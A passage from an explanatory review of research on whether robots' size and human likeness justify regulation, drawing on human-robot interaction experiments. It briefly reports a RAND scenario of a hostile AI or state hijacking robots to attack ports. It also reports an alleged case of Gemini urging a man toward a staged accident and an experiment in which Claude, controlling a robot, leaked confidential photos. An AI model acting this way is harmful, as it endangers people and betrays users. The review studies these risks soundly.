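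Liu proposes that large users of embodied AI report regularly on their machines and workers, and that certain changes automatically start a review. A review might begin if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu presents these thresholds only as an example and has not tested them.

The argument gives limited support to the claim that caution about robot bodies is justified, because it mostly concerns work and market power rather than physical injury. The deployment figures are also for conventional industrial robots, of which China installed 295,045 in 2024, or 54% of global demand. Liu acknowledges that there is little data on more general embodied AI.

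It is also too early to judge from experience whether the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation are excessive. The AI Act has applied generally since August 2026, but its main obligations for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Most of the Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Liu's reporting scheme would help people on either side judge this, because it would record robots' operating hours and safety incidents, the figures needed to compare robots with other machines.

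### The cost of restricting what robots can do

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, examines the danger that an attacker could take control of many robots at once. The attacker might be a hostile state or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In one scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the emergency services.

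Mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers make a robot more useful to its owner but also more dangerous if an attacker takes control of it. Vermeer and colleagues conclude that few, if any, broad restrictions on these capabilities would leave economic competitiveness unharmed. They prefer restrictions that depend on the setting, which would allow a vacuum robot in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre. They also recommend giving each robot only the hardware it needs, and in some cases limiting its speed, strength or range of motion. Ingold, who favours more regulation, also admits that safety assessments before sale could disadvantage US companies against foreign competitors.

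The RAND paper shows why a rule about a robot's body can match the risk. An arm can do things that a wheeled box cannot, and a humanoid can potentially do a wide range of things, so a hijacked humanoid could cause more kinds of harm. But human likeness is only a rough guide to capability. Ingold proposes four risk tiers and puts humanoids in care settings in the highest. A wheeled robot with two strong arms could also lift and drop a patient, but a literal reading of the proposal would put it in a lower tier.

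No attack like the one at the ports has happened, and Vermeer and colleagues note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. They argue for acting early because robot designs and standards are still cheap to change. Annual injury figures cannot show whether acting early is worth the cost, just as the death toll at Three Mile Island could not settle the argument about nuclear power.

### Jobs, public space, trade and company conduct

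Rules on robots may have little to do with how robots look. According to Liu, most public debate about embodied AI concerns jobs. Workers have reason to oppose a machine that replaces them, whatever its shape. Perlo and colleagues cite a dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, that successfully challenged port automation. Automated cranes don't look human, so the union's success did not depend on fear of humanlike machines.

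Residents may also object to how delivery companies use public space. The companies earn money from pavements that the public paid for, and their robots may obstruct people and film them. People who commented on driverless rides in San Francisco also worried about more than safety. A robot with several cameras raises the same privacy problem whether it is small and friendly-looking or large and ugly.

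Trade rivalry can produce restrictions even if the public likes robots. Many leading makers of humanoids are Chinese, and Vermeer and colleagues warn that dependence on them could expose the United States to espionage and sabotage. They suggest that the government consider ways to secure supply chains, support domestic manufacturers and monitor Chinese investment in US robotics firms. A law with these aims could restrict a Chinese humanoid but not an identical American one, and fear of the humanoid form would not explain that difference.

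Companies' behaviour is another possible cause. Perlo and colleagues expect the profits from embodied AI to encourage companies to resist oversight at the expense of safety. If a company hid an accident from a city and the city then withdrew its permit, the city would be responding to the company's dishonesty.

Researchers can test these explanations against the text and history of a rule. A rule meant to protect jobs should cover every machine that does the work, including those without arms or faces, and the workers at risk should be among its main supporters. If fear of physical form were the cause, officials would be more likely to treat machines differently because of their looks, even when they do the same job equally safely.

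The causes can also work together. In a footnote, Sunstein observes that interest groups influence regulation both directly and by raising or lowering public concern. A union that wants to protect jobs may campaign with a video of a menacing robot because the video persuades people who don't care about those jobs. Evidence that a union backed a rule therefore does not refute the third step of the chain unless a critic also shows that the rule would have passed without the public alarm.

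### Software as the greater danger

Perlo and colleagues respond to a possible objection that the risks of embodied AI are really those of large language models, the software behind chatbots, so making the models safe would make the robots safe too. Research priorities reflect this view. The Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), a nonprofit launched in 2026, reports that most AI safety work assumes dangerous AI will resemble today's language models and do harm by hacking computers or giving people harmful instructions. Software also spreads faster than robots, since a company can offer a new chatbot to millions of people in a day but has to build each robot.

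PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* opposes this priority but concedes that the most advanced AI systems would currently find it easier to get people to act for them than to control a robot. It also describes a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, which allegedly told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck near Miami International Airport. The man waited for the truck, but it never came and he went home. PAISI argues that an AI with a body would not have needed him. But if the allegation is true, it also shows that software can come close to causing physical harm without a body.

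PAISI's main concern is robot foundation models, large AI models that turn plain-language instructions into physical movements. Companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to develop them, but PAISI knows of almost no funding dedicated to their safety. These models often run on the robot itself, where a developer has less control over misuse than on its own servers. Safety training for chatbots may also fail to carry over to robots. In one experiment, Anthropic's language model Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and handed over the picture when asked, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

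PAISI seeks donations for work in this field, so it has an interest in presenting the field as neglected. Its funding comparison shows that little money goes to the problem but doesn't measure how large the problem is. The comparison also concerns researchers and funders, whereas the complaint that robots attract too much concern is usually about the public and lawmakers. Both could be right, since researchers might study robots too little even if the public worries about them too much.

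The contrast between robots and software is also less sharp than it seems. In RAND's worst cases, the danger comes from hostile software controlling capable robot bodies, so better software security would reduce the danger. Perlo and colleagues answer that safer language models would still leave some risks specific to robots, such as a malfunction during surgery.

### The factual questions that divide the views

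Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much extra protection a bystander deserves. Much of it depends on facts that researchers can investigate:

1. Does a machine's size, human likeness or body raise its perceived risk when its abilities and novelty stay the same? If not, the chain fails at its first step.
2. Do people who fear robots overestimate how often robots injure anyone, or do they know the risk is small and object to it anyway? Overestimates would support Sunstein, and accurate estimates would support Slovic and Roeser.
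3. How many injuries do robots cause per kilometre or hour of operation, compared with the people and machines they replace? Without such figures, nobody can show that a rule based on everyday accidents is disproportionate.
4. Would officials have adopted the same rule without public fear of robots? Evidence could come from the order of events, the groups that lobbied and the reasons officials gave at the time.
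5. Does the rule address something that causes harm, such as weight, speed, grip strength or weak cybersecurity, or only something that people find unsettling?
6. Does concern about robots leave less attention for AI without a body, or does it make people more concerned about AI in general? The claim that robots distract lawmakers requires the former.

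## Are people more afraid of larger robots?

People who meet robots in person often feel less safe or comfortable with taller ones, but most of the differences are small, and some experiments found none. A reliable difference would support the first step of the four-step chain, in which a machine's physical form raises its perceived risk.

Few experiments change height alone. *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment with robots between 35 and 170 cm tall. People felt more uncomfortable when the taller robot approached, but the researchers had made it taller by putting a humanoid body on top, so participants may have reacted to the height, the human likeness or both.

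A newer study, *Robots in the City* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also did not isolate the effect of size. It showed 25 people pairs of AI-generated images of streets in Seoul and asked which street looked safer. When one image contained a small wheeled delivery robot and the other a humanoid, participants chose the street with the humanoid in 24% of trials. However, the robots also differed in shape and in their jobs, because participants had read that the humanoid patrolled the street for security. Participants chose the street with the delivery robot over the same street without any robot in 59% of trials, so the small robot did not clearly make the street seem more dangerous.

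### How close people let a robot come

In *Effect of the Size Factor on Psychological Threat of a Mobile Robot*, Hiroi and Ito (2009) tested mobile robots that were 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 metres tall. In each trial, a robot drove towards a man from three metres away at up to 0.4 metres per second, and he pressed a switch to stop it when he felt anxious. The 19 participants tended to stop larger robots further away. In a questionnaire, they reported the most anxiety about the tallest robot, although the smallest also made some of them anxious. Testing three heights shows a trend better than testing two, but the sample was small and entirely male.

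*A Visual Method for Robot Proxemics Measurements* (van Oosterhout and Visser, 2008) used photographs to measure how far 106 visitors to a three-day arts and technology festival stood from two remote-controlled robots, one 175 cm tall and the other 112 cm. The visitors were interacting with the robots and did not know they were part of a study. Children stood 70.4 cm from the tall robot on average, but only 26.8 cm from the short one. Among teenagers and adults, the distance did not differ significantly between the two robots.

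The children may have kept back from the tall robot because it towered over them, but height was not the only difference between the robots. The designers built the short robot to appeal to children, and they put the tall one's screen at adult eye level, where a child may see it better from further away. Everyone in the photographs had chosen to approach a robot, so the study does not cover visitors who were too nervous to do so.

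Another experiment varied a robot's height and human likeness separately. In a British flat, 33 people each met one of four versions of the robot. It was either 1.2 or 1.4 m tall, and either looked mechanical or had a simple head and arms. Height had no detectable effect on how close people were comfortable letting the robot come. However, only eight or nine people met each version, and a difference of 20 cm may be too small to matter.

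*SensHRPS* (2025), which summarises recent reviews, concludes that people often want more distance from taller or more humanlike robots, but that tasks and measurements vary widely between studies. People also don't reduce their distance in proportion to a robot's size. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), 40 people walked up to NAO, a 58 cm humanoid placed roughly at their eye level. People usually stand 45 to 120 cm away when talking to a friend. Scaled down to NAO's height, that range would be 16 to 42 cm, but the participants stopped 48 cm away on average.

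### Ratings of safety and threat

Distance is an ambiguous measure of fear, so some researchers have also asked people how safe they feel. Joosse and colleagues had a robot drive up to each participant once, at no more than 0.69 metres per second. Some participants met the 78 cm Magabot and others the 163 cm Giraff. Both robots looked like a computer on wheels with eyes on the screen. The researchers also varied how abruptly the robots sped up and stopped, and whether an artificial engine noise rose and fell with their speed.

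Among the 80 people in the final analysis, the average rating for perceived safety was 3.69 out of 5 for the short robot and 3.29 for the tall one. This corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.47, close to a medium effect. The result was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the direction they had predicted. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if height had no effect.)

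Height did not affect how intelligent or likeable people found the robot. The engine noise affected both, and also how humanlike and lively the robot seemed, but not how safe it seemed. These results suggest that the tall robot's lower safety ratings did not just reflect a general dislike of it. But Magabot and Giraff were different products, and the researchers tested them about six months apart, so something other than height may have caused the difference in safety ratings.

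In an online experiment with 204 people, a robot's size made no significant difference overall to how dominant, competent, threatening and eerie participants rated it. The researchers edited photographs of the robot NAO so that it appeared either 55 cm or about 160 cm tall, with electric sockets or a group of people in the picture to show the scale. The robot also had either an expansive pose, such as standing with its hands on its hips, or a closed one. The expansive pose made it seem more dominant and competent, but not more threatening.

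This experiment used the same robot at both sizes, so it avoids the problem of comparing different products. But people often describe NAO as cute, and it may still look like a toy even when edited to look larger. The sample was also only large enough to reliably detect a medium effect, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of robot size.

### A robotic table at two heights

In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) made the best attempt to change a real robot's height without changing its design. They built a service table on wheels from stackable modules. It was 95 cm tall with one body module and 132 cm with two.

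They told 44 students that the experiment consisted of a short computer task. After the task, a researcher left the room, supposedly to arrange the students' course credits. The table then rolled in and stopped 110 cm from the student, who was sitting in an armchair. A tablet on top invited the student to answer a 300-question survey voluntarily, with a chance to stop after every 25 questions. A hidden operator controlled the table, which did not speak. Half of the students met the short version and half the tall one, with these results:

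| Outcome | Short table (95 cm) | Tall table (132 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who picked up the tablet | 17 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Questions answered, on average | 132.9 | 80.6 |
| Discomfort, 1 to 9 | 1.87 | 2.74 |
| Warmth, 1 to 9 | 3.64 | 3.73 |
| Competence, 1 to 9 | 5.37 | 5.55 |

The students answered about 52 more questions for the short table and felt less discomfort. Faber and colleagues describe both differences as significant, with p = 0.05, but by their own figures, both fall just short of the usual 5% threshold. Their F-test compares the variation that the table's height explains with the remaining variation between students. With 44 students, two groups and two control variables (the students' own height and age), F has to exceed about 4.08 to meet that threshold. It was 4.00 for the number of questions (p ≈ 0.052) and 3.9 for discomfort (p ≈ 0.055).

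A result does not become worthless by missing a threshold so narrowly. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation that height explains once the control variables have been taken into account:

partial η² = F / (F + 40) = 4.00 / 44.00 ≈ 0.09

The table's height explained about 9% of the remaining variation in how many questions students answered, which is a medium effect by convention. But the estimate is very imprecise. With an F of 4.00, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 105 questions. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would come close to significance by chance.

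The interviews were consistent with the ratings. Fourteen of the 22 students who met the short table described it positively, compared with eight of the 22 who met the tall one. One student said the tall table "made me nervous", and another called it "too tall and wide". But when students explained why they answered or stopped, they mentioned curiosity, a wish to help or an exam to study for, and none mentioned the table's features. Average discomfort was near the bottom of the scale even with the tall table, so the students were hardly frightened.

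### Why the results conflict

Size had no effect online but some effect in several live experiments. One reason may be that pictures convey size poorly and pose no danger. However, a simulated machine does not always cause a weaker reaction than a real one. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), participants squeezed a trigger to show how threatened they felt as a large driverless industrial vehicle passed them. When it took its most aggressive path, 90% pressed the trigger in virtual reality and 75% in real life. The study did not compare vehicles of different sizes, but it shows that results from one medium may not carry over to another.

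Whether people sit or stand could also affect how afraid they are of a robot, because it changes how the robot's height compares with their own. The eye level of a person in an armchair is probably between the heights of Faber and colleagues' two tables. Faber and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Hiroi and Ito in which people preferred to talk to a robot that did not reach their eye level. If eye level matters, a 132 cm robot could unsettle someone in a chair but not someone standing. The festival study is some evidence against this, since adults' own height had no significant effect on how far they stood from either robot. A better test would have the same people meet the same robot both sitting and standing.

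Taller robots are also usually heavier and bulkier, and even Faber and colleagues' tall table had an extra module. None of these experiments changed a robot's weight while keeping its height the same. Since heavier robots hit harder, people who keep away from a tall one may be reasonably guessing that it is heavy.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because studies measure different things. People tend to see taller humans as more competent and authoritative, and taller robots can benefit from a similar association. Faber and colleagues describe an experiment by Rae and colleagues with telepresence robots, which let a remote operator talk to people through a screen on wheels. When the robot was shorter than the participants, its operator had less authority and the participants felt more dominant. Faber and colleagues also cite research by Gervasi and colleagues that associates larger industrial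 robots with more trust. A tall robot could seem more authoritative but make people less comfortable, so it could score well in an experiment about authority and badly in one about comfort.

The mixed results may also be due to chance. With 22 people in each group, an experiment has only about a 37% probability of detecting a medium effect. Joosse and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 184 participants instead of 80. If height has a modest effect, experiments this small should produce a mixture of positive and null results, much as they have.

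### Posture and reach

A robot can become more or less imposing without changing size. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) tested this with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot fitted with an arm. In its "dominant" form, Spot trotted with its legs extended and arm raised. In its "submissive" form, it crawled with its legs bent and arm retracted. Each of 21 participants walked past the robot 32 times, either head-on in a 1.2 m wide corridor or at a crossing.

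The participants gave the submissive robot an average safety rating of 3.5 out of 5 and the dominant one 3.2. This difference was highly statistically significant, but no larger than the difference in ratings between crossing the robot's path and meeting it head-on. The robot's posture had no detectable effect on how much space people left when they passed it or on who reached the crossing first.

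This experiment does not fully separate posture from size, because extending the legs and raising the arm also made Spot taller. One participant felt intimidated because the dominant robot "matched with my eye level". The two forms also differed in gait. But another participant's remark suggests that posture can matter apart from size. This participant preferred the dominant robot because the other form's low crouch resembled an animal stalking its prey and "felt like it might pounce".

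In *Stop! That is Close Enough* (2016), Obaid, Sandoval and colleagues found that 22 people stopped an average of 35.1 cm from a NAO robot when it was sitting and 50.0 cm away when it was standing. People may have come closer to the sitting robot because it was shorter or because it was less likely to step forward suddenly.

In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it when it reached the limit of what felt comfortable. The robot's arms either hung down or extended forward by 25, 35 or 45 cm, while its height and gait stayed the same. People stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away when its arms were fully extended than when they hung down, and rated their comfort more than a point lower on a seven-point scale.

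The extra distance may simply reflect the length of the robot's arms, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so arms that reach 45 cm forward take up 45 cm of the gap. Since people stopped the robot only 31 to 36 cm farther away, its hands ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its torso had been with the arms down. People therefore made room for most of the robot's reach but did not keep an extra margin. A rule requiring robots to retract their arms while moving near people would address both this discomfort and the risk of the arms injuring someone, which a height limit would not remove.

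### Size and support for regulation

None of these experiments measured support for regulation, and no study appears to have tested whether a robot's size affects it. Someone who stops a 1.8 m robot further away than a 0.6 m one may still see no need for a law, because they can stop the robot themselves. Most participants were students or other young adults in a laboratory, so the results are weak evidence of how older or disabled pedestrians would react to a large robot on a narrow pavement.

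It is also unclear whether unease about large robots fades as people get used to them. The students in Faber and colleagues' study encountered the table only once. In the experiment with Spot, participants who had encountered the robot in person rated it slightly less safe than those who knew it only from photos and videos (3.3 versus 3.5), so experience may not always reassure people. Some of those who had encountered it in person said its stumbles and inconsistent movements had made them less confident around it.

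To test whether size affects support for rules, researchers could describe the same delivery robot at two heights and two weights, and give every participant the same injury figures. They could then ask separately about a speed limit, a licence and a ban. If people wanted stricter rules for the taller robot at the same weight, its appearance would be influencing their views on regulation. If only weight mattered, people would be responding to a real source of danger. Limits based on weight, which some governments already apply to driverless trucks, would then suit that concern better than limits on height.

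## Do humanlike robots cause fear or trust?

People tend to like robots more when they look somewhat human (humanoids), but robots that could pass for a real person (androids) often unsettle them. Reactions also depend on what people believe a robot can do and on its job. The evidence that a robot's form makes it seem riskier is therefore stronger for androids than for humanoids, but companies now want to sell humanoids for homes and warehouses.

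### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, up to a point. Liking drops sharply when robots look almost but not quite human, then recovers when they are indistinguishable from people. The drop is known as the uncanny valley. On a graph of liking against human likeness, an industrial arm would be near the left edge, a humanoid on the slope up to the first peak, and many androids in the valley.

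A straight line cannot describe this pattern. The simplest equation that can is a cubic one, in which h stands for human likeness and researchers estimate the other four numbers from people's ratings:

liking = a + b × h + c × h² + d × h³

Without the last term, the curve can turn only once, so it could show liking rise and then fall, but not rise again. Testing Mori's whole claim therefore requires ratings of robots across the full range of human likeness, including some that look almost human.

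In a meta-analysis, Mara, Appel and Gnambs statistically combined the results of 49 studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots on the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likeability. People liked robots more as human likeness rose from low to medium. But few of the studies used highly humanlike robots, which are rare, so the data could not show whether liking falls at that level.

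A second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman, 2022), found strong negative reactions to entities that look nearly human. It included 72 of the 468 studies considered. The effect, measured with Hedges' g (similar to Cohen's d), was large both in studies that compared separate robots or characters (1.20) and in studies that gradually blended one image into another (0.94). It was among the largest when people rated how threatening something looked. However, the research covers virtual characters as well as robots, and it is easier to show that people react badly to some near-human faces than to confirm the exact curve Mori drew.

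The two meta-analyses are compatible. Most robots in human-robot interaction experiments are on the upward slope, where human likeness helps, while researchers studying the uncanny valley deliberately include faces that might fall into it.

Researchers disagree about why androids can make people uneasy. An android may remind people of death, or be hard to classify as a human or a machine. Its face may also lead people to expect smooth human movement, so its mechanical movement unpleasantly surprises them. In all of these explanations, people can feel uneasy without thinking that the android will hurt them.

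Aubel, Pikturniene and Joye (2022), in *Risk Perception and Risk Behavior in Response to Service Robot Anthropomorphism*, measured uncanniness and perceived risk. They asked 293 people to imagine investing money at a bank with a robot's help, and showed each participant one of four pictures: the mechanical-looking robot Ethon 2, the humanoid Pepper, the android Erica, or a real person presented as a robot. On a seven-point scale, concern about privacy averaged 3.66 for Ethon 2, 3.10 for Pepper, 3.88 for Erica and 3.64 for the person. Participants also found Pepper the least uncanny and Erica the most, as Mori's curve would predict.

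The other three kinds of perceived risk, such as worry about the service's reliability, did not differ significantly across the four pictures. The pictures also did not affect how much risk people took when choosing between safe and risky investments. Participants rated Pepper and Erica as almost equally humanlike (2.63 and 2.68 out of 7), so something else about Erica may have put them off. But two of the three questions behind that rating were about free will and intentions, so the rating may have missed an obvious difference in looks.

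### Androids and the line between people and machines

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, proposed that androids disturb people because they threaten what makes humans distinct. The idea comes from research on human groups, whose members like to see their own group as different from others and often react harshly to impostors. An android could provoke a similar reaction, even though it doesn't choose to pass as human.

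In their first study, 182 Italians each saw photographs of one robot. It was either mechanical, such as a snake robot or a four-legged machine for inspecting a damaged nuclear plant, or a humanoid or an android. They then rated whether the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, could damage relationships, could easily serve evil purposes and would soon control humans. The average of these answers is a measure of perceived damage. In the second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three types. Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, later repeated the procedure with students in the Netherlands, with similar results:

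| Perceived damage, 1 to 7 | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, 182 adults | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Ferrari and colleagues, 51 students | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Müller and colleagues, 55 students | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |

In the first study, the difference between androids and mechanical robots corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.74, nearly a large effect. The difference between humanoids and mechanical robots was less than half that size and not statistically significant. A score of 4 meant people neither agreed nor disagreed with the statements, so even the androids caused at most mild concern on average.

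To find out why androids scored higher, both teams used mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable explains the link between two others. In the first Italian study, the type of robot no longer predicted perceived damage once the analysis accounted for people's ratings of how humanlike the robot was. Whether people credited the robot with feelings did not affect this result. In the second study, androids also scored highest on blurring the boundary between humans and machines, which explained part of their higher damage scores.

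Mediation analysis alone can't establish causes, because people who dislike a robot for another reason may also be more likely to say it blurs boundaries. One of the three statements used to measure human likeness, that the robot looks "too much like a human", is already a complaint. The damage scale also mixes identity threat with realistic threat, although Ferrari and colleagues report a similar pattern for each of its four statements.

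Photographs may exaggerate the problem. Ferrari and colleagues mention a study in which 24 people interacted with an actual android, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive. But photographs also hide the awkward movements that can make an android unsettling.

### Human likeness combined with superior ability

A humanlike robot may seem more threatening if it can also outperform people. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) varied robots' appearance and stated ability separately. Their 311 US participants watched a four-minute documentary-style film of robots cleaning, driving and looking after the elderly. The film included a one-minute interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like its engineer, or the small humanoid NAO. Half of the participants heard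 that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that the robots could do these things.

The researchers filmed both robots against a plain background so that they appeared similar in size, and gave them the same recorded voice. In a pilot study with 85 people, the android seemed more humanlike (5.10 versus 4.05 out of 7) but no more capable. Differences in size or assumed ability are therefore less likely to explain the results.

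Participants then rated robots in general as a realistic threat, for instance to jobs and safety, and as an identity threat, for instance to human uniqueness. They also read about the National Robotics Initiative, a US government research programme, and rated their support for it and for spending taxpayers' money on robotics research. The averages were:

| Outcome | Android, outperforms humans | Humanoid, outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | Humanoid, no comparison |
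|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat, 1 to 7 | 4.88 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat, 1 to 7 | 4.56 | 3.65 | 3.87 | 3.74 |
| Support for research, 1 to 10 | 5.12 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 5.21 |

The android made robots seem more threatening than the humanoid did only when participants also heard that robots could outperform humans. In that case, it increased realistic threat by about 0.50 standard deviations and identity threat by about 0.59, both medium effects. The claim about outperforming humans had no significant effect on people who saw the humanoid.

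Support for research is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring opinions on policy. Among people told that robots could outperform humans, those who saw the android gave 0.73 points less support than those who saw the humanoid. Among people not told this, those who saw the android gave 0.73 points more. Neither difference was quite statistically significant on its own, but the two differed significantly from each other (p = 0.008). Support averaged 5.53 for both robots across the two versions of the film, so the android's looks had no consistent effect.

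People who felt more threatened by robots tended to support research less. The correlation was −0.45 for realistic threat (worries about jobs and safety) and −0.30 for identity threat (worries about human uniqueness). But people who oppose public funding for research do not necessarily want restrictions. Someone might oppose the research programme because they would rather spend the money on hospitals, and someone who fears robots might want more research to make them safe.

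The experiment also used only one android and one humanoid. The android, Geminoid HI-2, looks like an adult man, and the humanoid, NAO, looks like a toy, so the android might have seemed more threatening because of its apparent age or sex. Repeating the experiment with several robots of each type would show whether the result comes from human likeness in general.

### Robots that can ignore commands

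Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied the robots' supposed autonomy rather than their looks. US participants watched a video of robots performing various tasks. Some saw supposedly autonomous robots that could disregard human commands, while others saw robots that could only follow commands. The first group regarded robots in general as a greater realistic and identity threat, had more negative attitudes towards them, and was more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain these attitudes, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor.

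The autonomous robots could also disobey, so this result does not show that people object to autonomy itself. A delivery robot that steers itself but always stops on its operator's command is autonomous in a much weaker sense, and people might accept it as readily as a remote-controlled one.

Beliefs about autonomy can also matter without a robot body. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched two digital characters have an emotional conversation. People who believed the characters were autonomous AIs, rather than controlled by humans or scripted, found them especially eerie.

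### Human likeness and trust

Designers have reasons to make robots humanlike despite these findings. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite research in which people vandalised humanlike robots less and treated them less harshly than machinelike ones. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with around 6,000 participants and found that humanlike design had a medium positive effect on people's responses overall, most consistently when the robot's role was social. However, it did not make people feel physically safer.

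People also tend to trust humanlike machines more. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, cite meta-analytic evidence for this across a wide range of artificial agents. Their own experiment shows how hard it is to identify the cause. They had 1,256 people, mostly from the United States, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They tested eight versions of the chatbot, varying its image (a picture of a computer or a photograph of a person), its name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156") and its writing style (friendly or procedural).

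Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. But people who perceived the chatbot as more humanlike, whichever version they had used, trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust (confidence in an adviser's competence) and 0.59 for affective trust (a feeling that the adviser is warm and means well). Reani and colleagues interpret perceived human likeness as the cause of this trust, but it could equally be the result, since people who like a chatbot's advice may start to think of it as more human.

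The lack of a difference between versions isn't strong evidence against their interpretation either. The friendliest version scored only 0.57 points higher on perceived human likeness than the most mechanical one, on a seven-point scale. If perceived human likeness does cause trust, a difference that size would raise cognitive trust by only about 0.12 points, based on the correlation. With about 157 people per version, the experiment was probably too small to detect that effect.

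People who saw the chatbot as more human had more confidence in its competence, and those with more confidence thought its recommended investment less risky. But among people with the same level of trust, those who saw the chatbot as more human thought the investment slightly riskier, especially if they said they knew a lot about finance. These people may find a chatty style out of place in a financial adviser. Affective trust also went with slightly higher perceived risk in one of the main analyses, although according to the paper's abstract, both kinds of trust reduce it.

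The chatbot had no body, and the risk was losing money on an investment. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether a humanoid in the street would seem dangerous. It is more relevant to robots that give advice, for example about medication.

### Dangerous jobs

A humanlike appearance can be a disadvantage when a robot has to protect people. *Detrimental effects of anthropomorphism on the perceived physical safety of artificial agents* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which people judged humanlike agents physically less safe than machinelike ones in dangerous situations, and therefore felt less safe themselves. The agents included rescue robots, home security robots and self-driving cars. The effect was weaker when people did not consider the situation dangerous.

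Two members of the team, Chan and Li, give a reason in *Appearance of Artificial Agents*, a summary for businesses. They say humanlike features can make a machine look weak. Participants even viewed a self-driving car's safety more favourably when it had an aggressive "face" than when it had a friendly one. If people were afraid that the car would attack them, one would expect the reverse. They seem to have wanted a machine strong enough to keep them safe.

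"Less safe" can therefore mean two things. A person who thinks that a humanoid might attack or crush them may want it off the street. Someone who thinks it is too flimsy to carry them out of a fire may refuse to rely on it, or want the government to set a minimum performance standard, but has no reason to want a ban. Researchers can't distinguish between these views with a questionnaire that asks only how safe a robot seems.

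### Humanoids as helpers at home

Radka, Layne and Cakmak, in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, studied a use that several companies are now advertising. In 2025 they reported two online studies with 76 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. The participants saw AI-generated images of older adults receiving help with eight tasks, either from a humanoid or from a machine designed for that task, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner. In the first study, 40 people said which they would prefer to have in their home:

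| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose robot | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

The humanoid was the more popular choice for half of the tasks, so people did not object to its shape itself. In the second study, 36 people rated both types of robot in detail. They felt significantly safer with the special-purpose machine for five of the eight tasks, and did not feel safer with the humanoid for any. Even so, they typically said they would feel safe with the humanoid for everything except being carried up or down stairs. They sensibly feared that the robot might trip, malfunction or run out of battery while holding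 someone on the stairs.

Participants also had more privacy concerns about the humanoid when it helped with dressing, medication or stairs. Some blamed its blank black face, which reminded one person of a security camera. A special-purpose machine with the same cameras could record as much, so participants were partly judging the risk by appearance.

Familiarity may explain much of the preference for special-purpose robots. In the first study, most participants chose the special-purpose robot over the humanoid for four tasks: medication, getting around, stairs and vacuuming. For these tasks, the special-purpose robot resembled a product that people can already buy. The humanoid did better for dressing, cooking and laundry, where the alternative was a robot arm that is still largely a research idea. The humanoid was also bulkier than many of the alternatives, so its size may have counted against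 it as much as its human shape.

The second study suggests why people might support regulation even if they are not personally afraid. Participants mostly disagreed with negative statements about robots in their own lives, but agreed with negative statements about robots' effects on society. Similarly, in a 2012 European Union poll that Ferrari and colleagues cite, 70% of respondents had a positive attitude to robots, but more than 60% thought it inappropriate to use them to care for children, the elderly or disabled people. A limit on using robots for such care would apply whatever they looked like.

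People who depend on assistance may be harder to persuade. Radka and colleagues asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, and all six said no. Six people cannot represent everyone with a disability, but they had experience that the online participants lacked.

### Cultural differences

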